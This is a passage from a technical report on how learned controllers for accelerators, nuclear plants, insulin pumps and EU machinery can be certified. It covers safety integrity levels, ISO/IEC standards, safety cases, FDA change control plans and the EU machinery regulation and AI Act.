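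To freeze a version of a controller, engineers need to save the code, the training data, the reward, the scaling of each sensor and the limits on each command as well as the weights, since a change to any of these can change how the control loop behaves. In *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex*, Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues (2026) plan separate registries for code, software environments, training experiments and finished models, along with a system to monitor models in operation. Most automation at Fermilab still uses fixed scripts and simple feedback loops, and automated searches for better settings have largely remained in development.

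A new version can go through the same stages as the first: simulation, a silent run beside the current controller, a weak beam, then full power. Engineers should keep the old version available in case the new one does badly, but the machine may have changed since the old version was trained. The AWAKE policies stopped working after weeks or months, and at SuperKEKB, settings that had worked well often did worse when operators reused them. Engineers should test the old version on the machine as it is now before relying on it, or fall back on a classical controller.

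Engineers should find the cause of drift before updating the policy. Useful warning signs are a rise in beam loss or in the number of steps the policy needs to correct a disturbance. Miceli and colleagues allow for automatically triggered retraining. Retraining may help if the machine has changed, but if a sensor has drifted, it teaches the policy to accept the wrong reading. The loss figures may then look better while the beam gets worse, so engineers should check the sensors against an independent measurement before retraining.

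## Can a learned controller be certified under current standards and law?

Whether a learned controller can be certified depends mainly on its job. A network fits existing industrial standards fairly well when it is an ordinary controller and a separate, independent device provides the protection. The process industry has no established route for approving a network as the protective device itself. Medical devices differ because the controller sometimes has no independent device to back it up. A retrained network needs new evidence, and for some machines an outside assessor has to accept that evidence before the controller goes into service.

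### Safety functions and their targets

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to a danger, as when a switch cuts the power to an overheating element. The general standard is IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 applies its method to process plants such as refineries. Engineers list the hazards, estimate how often each would cause harm without protection, and decide what frequency they can tolerate. If the estimate is higher than that, they add safety functions to reduce it. Each safety function gets a safety integrity level (SIL), which limits how often it may fail dangerously.

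| SIL | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The middle column applies to functions the plant needs at most once a year, such as a thermal fuse. The hourly figures apply to functions it needs more often or continuously.

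Suppose the water bath's controller would let the water reach 60 °C once every ten years, and the laboratory can tolerate one such event in 5,000 years. The thermal fuse must then fail no more than once in 500 demands, which falls under SIL 2. If a learned controller overheats the water once a year, the limit is once in 5,000 demands, which is SIL 3. If it overheats the water every week, the SIL depends on the fuse's dangerous failures per hour instead. One in 5,000 years is 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is again SIL 3. An unreliable controller is therefore allowed, but the laboratory has to pay for better protection.

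The controller itself has no SIL in this example. IEC 61511 does not let engineers assume that an ordinary control system, whatever technology it uses, fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about once in 11 years. By the 3/n rule, a network would have to run for 34 years without a failure to demonstrate even that rate. Engineers can instead assume a worse rate and choose a stronger protective device.

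A SIL also sets requirements for how engineers develop the function. Because software faults come from the design, the standards prescribe development methods that become stricter at higher SILs. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults in safety software at SIL 2 and above. Fink and colleagues reported in 2025 that IEC 61511 does not consider neural networks for safety instrumented systems, the combinations of sensors, logic and valves that carry out safety functions.

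That omission leaves an assessor without agreed criteria, though it is not a ban. For conventional safety software, the assessor can trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it. Requirements can't be traced to a network's weights in the same way, so the developer would have to propose a different kind of evidence and persuade the assessor to accept it.

### Certifying the guard instead

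The usual solution is to keep the network out of the safety function and certify a protective device instead. An assessor examines the device, its separation from the network and the assumed number of demands on it. The network can change without a new certificate for the device, as long as the separation remains and the assumed number of demands still holds.

The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) favour a similar approach in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They suggest that conventional systems could limit an AI component's inputs and outputs. If every output within those limits is safe, trust can depend on the overall design instead of the component.

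They also show how a system with no safety role can weaken protection. In their example, an AI system analyses turbine maintenance data at a nuclear plant and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, each trip can shut down the reactor, and the reactor's safety systems have to act more often than their designers intended. A safety assessment that covered only equipment with a formal safety classification would miss this.

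The regulators acknowledge that conventional technology cannot always intervene in time to prevent the consequences of an AI failure, and that using AI in such cases may be very hard to justify. Controlling a tokamak plasma is probably one of these cases.

### Documents written for AI

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for designing safety functions. It also sorts AI technologies into three classes by how well engineers can assure them. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class, the second needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for the third. A small network with three inputs and a complete proof of its output limits would have a much stronger case for certification than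 a large one that processes camera images.

TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements, so nobody can certify that a controller complies with it. Its planned successor, TS 22440, would change that, because ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements* is meant to provide requirements as well as guidance for the same three uses. The series also has separate parts for guidance and examples. According to the entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, the examples were still a committee draft when the comment period closed in April 2026.

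| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in and around safety functions | Published in January 2024; information only |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | The same subject, with requirements | In preparation; examples at committee draft in April 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Robustness of neural networks | Overview published in 2021, part on formal methods in 2023 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Published in December 2024 |

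ISO/IEC 24029 describes ways to assess whether a network's output stays stable when its input changes slightly. It is useful for a controller with a smooth output, but less so for one that chooses between modes, like CERN's cooling-tower network.

ISO/PAS 8800 extends the existing vehicle safety framework to AI. It covers the whole life of a system, from safety requirements and training data to monitoring in operation. An instrument team could borrow this structure, but complying with it would have no formal standing outside road vehicles. Fink and colleagues write that TR 5469, ISO/IEC 24029 and ISO/PAS 8800 recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. Engineers can follow that advice for small controllers but not yet for one like LIGO's, as the verification results for feedback loops show.

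### Arguing that a controller is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and place. It suits a new technology because the developer can choose the evidence, whereas a standard may require methods that don't work for a neural network. The developer has to explain why the evidence supports each claim, and a reviewer can challenge the weakest step.

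Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation, a main claim branches into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. A bowtie diagram puts a dangerous event in the middle, with its causes on the left, its consequences on the right and the barriers against each along the connecting lines. A project described by Farrell and colleagues used both kinds of diagram for an underwater vehicle that follows pipes on the seabed. The team verified parts of the overall control loop and the neural networks that interpret sonar images.

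For the water bath, the main claim could be that water at 60 °C reaches a user at most once in 5,000 years. The context would include a room between 15 and 25 °C, trained staff and one frozen version of the network. Four smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The thermal fuse fails at most once in 500 demands | Manufacturer's certificate and regular replacement | Mineral deposits insulate the fuse from the water |
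| The network cannot affect the fuse | Wiring diagram; test with the network's output fixed at full heating | Someone adds a software override |
| The network causes at most one demand in ten years | Power cap, proof of the safety filter and operating records | The heating element or the room changes |
| Changes to the network do not invalidate the argument | Version records and a fixed set of tests after retraining | An engineer loads new weights directly |

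The third claim is the weakest. Supporting it at 95% confidence from operating records alone would take 30 years without a demand, so the evidence has to come mainly from the cap and the filter. Alternatively, the team could assume one demand a year, which three years without a demand would support, and fit protection that meets SIL 3. That would probably require two independent cut-outs instead of one fuse. A second safety case could cover the experiment's data, with claims about temperature noise and sensor drift, but no safety standard described here requires one.

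A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify serious fire hazards. The people who prepared the safety case had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. A team that has watched a network run smoothly for a month could make the same mistake, so someone outside the team should review its safety case.

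### Nuclear plants

The joint nuclear paper sorts AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy they have. It puts AI-optimised control and protection algorithms in the most demanding of its four groups, where a failure could have serious consequences and people may not have time to check an output before the plant acts on it. A system in that group must either work correctly or have a more robust system to limit the damage.

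The regulators say there is currently no method to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. Engineers therefore can't make a straightforward SIL claim for the component, although they can estimate its error rate under tested conditions.

The paper recommends using the simplest technology that will do the job. Where an operator still wants AI, the regulators suggest a gap analysis, in which the operator identifies the relevant existing standards, notes where the AI system does not fit them, and covers each gap with additional measures. The regulators would tolerate some failures if the benefit clearly outweighed the risk. For example, an AI-controlled manipulator could replace a worker's hands in a glove box, a sealed enclosure for handling radioactive material. The worker would receive less radiation, and the risk that the manipulator damages the enclosure might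 be negligible by comparison.

The NRC, the US regulator, presents the paper as the three regulators' joint principles, though it is neither a set of requirements nor formal guidance. Approval in one country would not bind the others.

Britain has gone further in testing how its rules would apply. UK operators must reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", the point at which reducing them further would take expense and effort grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They must show in a safety case that they have done so. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes a project in which ONR and other regulators examined proposed AI systems with nuclear companies before any licensing decision. The regulators found no fundamental reason the proposals would be incompatible with existing rules.

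However, the proposals used networks to interpret images, not to control equipment. ONR also states that the findings are not a formal regulatory position and that an independent team would assess any real application. Some of its advice would still suit a learned controller, such as using extra protective measures during commissioning and early operation until operators understand the new system's risks. An accelerator team could do this by starting with a weak beam, as at Injector 2.

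### Insulin dosing

An insulin pump cannot remove insulin once it has delivered it, and an overdose can cause unconsciousness or death. The software can stop delivery and warn the user when glucose falls, but much of the risk comes from the decision to deliver a dose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore reviews the dosing software itself.

In May 2023, the FDA cleared dosing software for the iLet, an insulin pump system from the American company Beta Bionics, for people aged six and over with type 1 diabetes. The user enters their body weight, and the software adapts the doses to glucose readings from a sensor. It is one of the clearest examples of an approved controller that changes in use and can cause serious harm. But it uses adaptive control, which adjusts a designed set of rules to each patient, rather than a trained neural network. The clearance therefore shows that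 regulators can accept adaptation within a known structure, although it gives little indication of how they would treat a neural network.

Retraining is a separate problem, because a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. If the manufacturer follows the approved plan, it can make those changes without another submission.

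A plan for a hypothetical insulin network could allow retraining once a year on data from new users. The manufacturer would test each version on the same simulated patients and on recorded data held out of training, and would release it only if dangerously low glucose became no more common in any age group. Adding heart rate as an input or extending the network to a new group of patients would fall outside the plan.

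Under such a plan, each new version still needs fresh evidence, but the regulator and the manufacturer agree beforehand on what that evidence will be. A laboratory could make a similar agreement with its own safety committee.

### Machinery in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety requirements for machinery and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers assemblies with a drive system and at least one moving part. A cooling-tower fan fits that definition, but a tokamak coil or accelerator magnet on its own appears not to.

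Any control system under the regulation must keep faults and logic errors from causing hazardous situations. A machine also may not change its own settings or rules in a way that could be hazardous, even while learning. Control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" must also keep the machine within its defined task and space and allow it to be corrected at all times. If software performs a safety function in such a system, the system must be able to record data on its safety decisions, and the records must be kept for a year.

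Stricter rules apply when machine learning performs a safety function. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, safety components with self-evolving behaviour are among six categories that an outside body must assess. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a network with frozen weights is covered, though the phrase more naturally describes one that keeps learning. A frozen network that performs a safety function would still count as safety software and be subject to the general duties for such software.

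Retraining is a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates or increases a risk, and the machine then needs new protective measures. A planned update does not meet this definition, so manufacturers have a reason to describe future retraining in their original risk assessment. Unlike the FDA's plans, however, this exclusion is only part of a definition and involves no agreed tests for each update.

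#### The link to the AI Act

Many of these machines would also have come under the EU's AI Act, which sets additional duties for high-risk systems. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed this to avoid overlapping rules. The European Commission must now add the relevant AI requirements to the machinery regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

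The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in other regulated products and to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of uses, which includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Manufacturers of self-evolving machinery therefore face the basic machinery duties in January 2027 and the more detailed AI requirements up to 19 months later. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation for occupational safety, notes that harmonised standards on AI in machinery are not yet available. A manufacturer that follows such standards can presume that its product meets the corresponding legal requirements.

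It is harder to determine whether a learned controller counts as a safety component under the AI Act. The Omnibus excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of purposes such as automation or performance optimisation, but it includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. For example, a network that sets a fan's speed to save electricity is used for optimisation, but a wrong command could overspeed the fan and throw a blade. If a separate speed limiter would stop the fan first, one could argue that the network's failure endangers nobody. The amended definition does not settle whether to judge the failure with or without the limiter. A manufacturer that relies on this argument should document it before putting the machine on the market.

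### How the sectors differ, and where laboratories stand

| | UK nuclear plants | US medical devices | EU machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer has to show | Risk is as low as reasonably practicable | The device is safe and effective for its stated use | The machine meets the essential safety requirements |
| Outside review | Regulator assesses the safety case | FDA reviews most higher-risk devices before sale | Compulsory for self-evolving safety components and some other products |
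| Retraining | Part of the operator's change control | Possible under a plan approved in advance | Planned updates are not substantial modifications |

Many research instruments fall outside the European Union's product rules. The machinery regulation excludes machinery specially designed for temporary research use in laboratories. It also excludes machinery for nuclear installations if complying with the regulation might undermine nuclear safety. The AI Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

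The machinery exemption covers only temporary equipment made specially for research. A test rig that runs for six months probably qualifies, but a permanent cooling tower at a research centre meets neither condition. A laboratory that builds a machine for its own use counts as a manufacturer. Laws on worker safety and radiation apply whether or not the instrument is a commercial product.

For most of the experiments described so far, the laboratory's own machine-protection and safety reviewers decide in practice whether a trial goes ahead. They can approve one quickly because they know the instrument and can limit the trial, for instance to a weak beam or the last second of a plasma discharge. But they often work for the same organisation as the people who want the trial, and laboratories rarely publish their reviews. Product law focuses mainly on harm to people, property and the environment,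 so these reviewers are usually the only ones who consider whether a controller will corrupt the data.

Industrial use can also proceed without a certificate for the network. In 2023, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa announced that the chemical company ENEOS Materials had formally adopted its reinforcement-learning controller for a distillation column, after a 35-day trial in 2022 and a longer period of operation. The controller ran for longer than in any instrument trial described above, and it controlled a hazardous process. The plant operator made the decision to adopt it, and the announcement was not a SIL certificate for the learned policy. In the nuclear sector, ONR reports only limited examples of AI in operation, particularly in support of safety-related functions.

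### Do the standards need to change?

ONR has argued since 2024 that its existing framework can handle AI. The rules are "technology neutral", in ONR's words, because they set the required level of safety and let the operator choose how to meet it. A rule about neural networks might soon be out of date, and it could distract from whether the plant is safe. Keeping networks behind conventional safeguards also lets engineers use standards backed by decades of experience.

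A project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency recommended forming a group to develop more specific guidance, according to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*. Topics would include the safe operating range of an AI system, how to express its uncertainty and how to validate it. Without such guidance, two assessors could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results. Farrell and colleagues also consider the assurance of autonomous systems an unresolved problem.

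A general duty to keep risk low can cover a neural network without amendment, but an assessor still has to decide how much testing or proof is enough. A research report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) found the regulator's safety principles strong but concluded that the guidance beneath them needs interpretation and additional reasoning before assessors can apply it to machine learning. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* reports that, in an earlier sandbox trial, the regulators acknowledged that little established good practice existed for regulating AI. ONR has also commissioned a programme of further work, NCC Group's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026).

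The case for new standards is therefore strongest for networks that perform a safety function, such as a learned detector that decides when to dump a beam. Because the network is itself the guard, operators cannot rely on a conventional one to avoid the problem. For a controller behind an independent interlock, a new standard would be less urgent than agreement on how many demands the controller may place on the interlock and which tests it must repeat after retraining.
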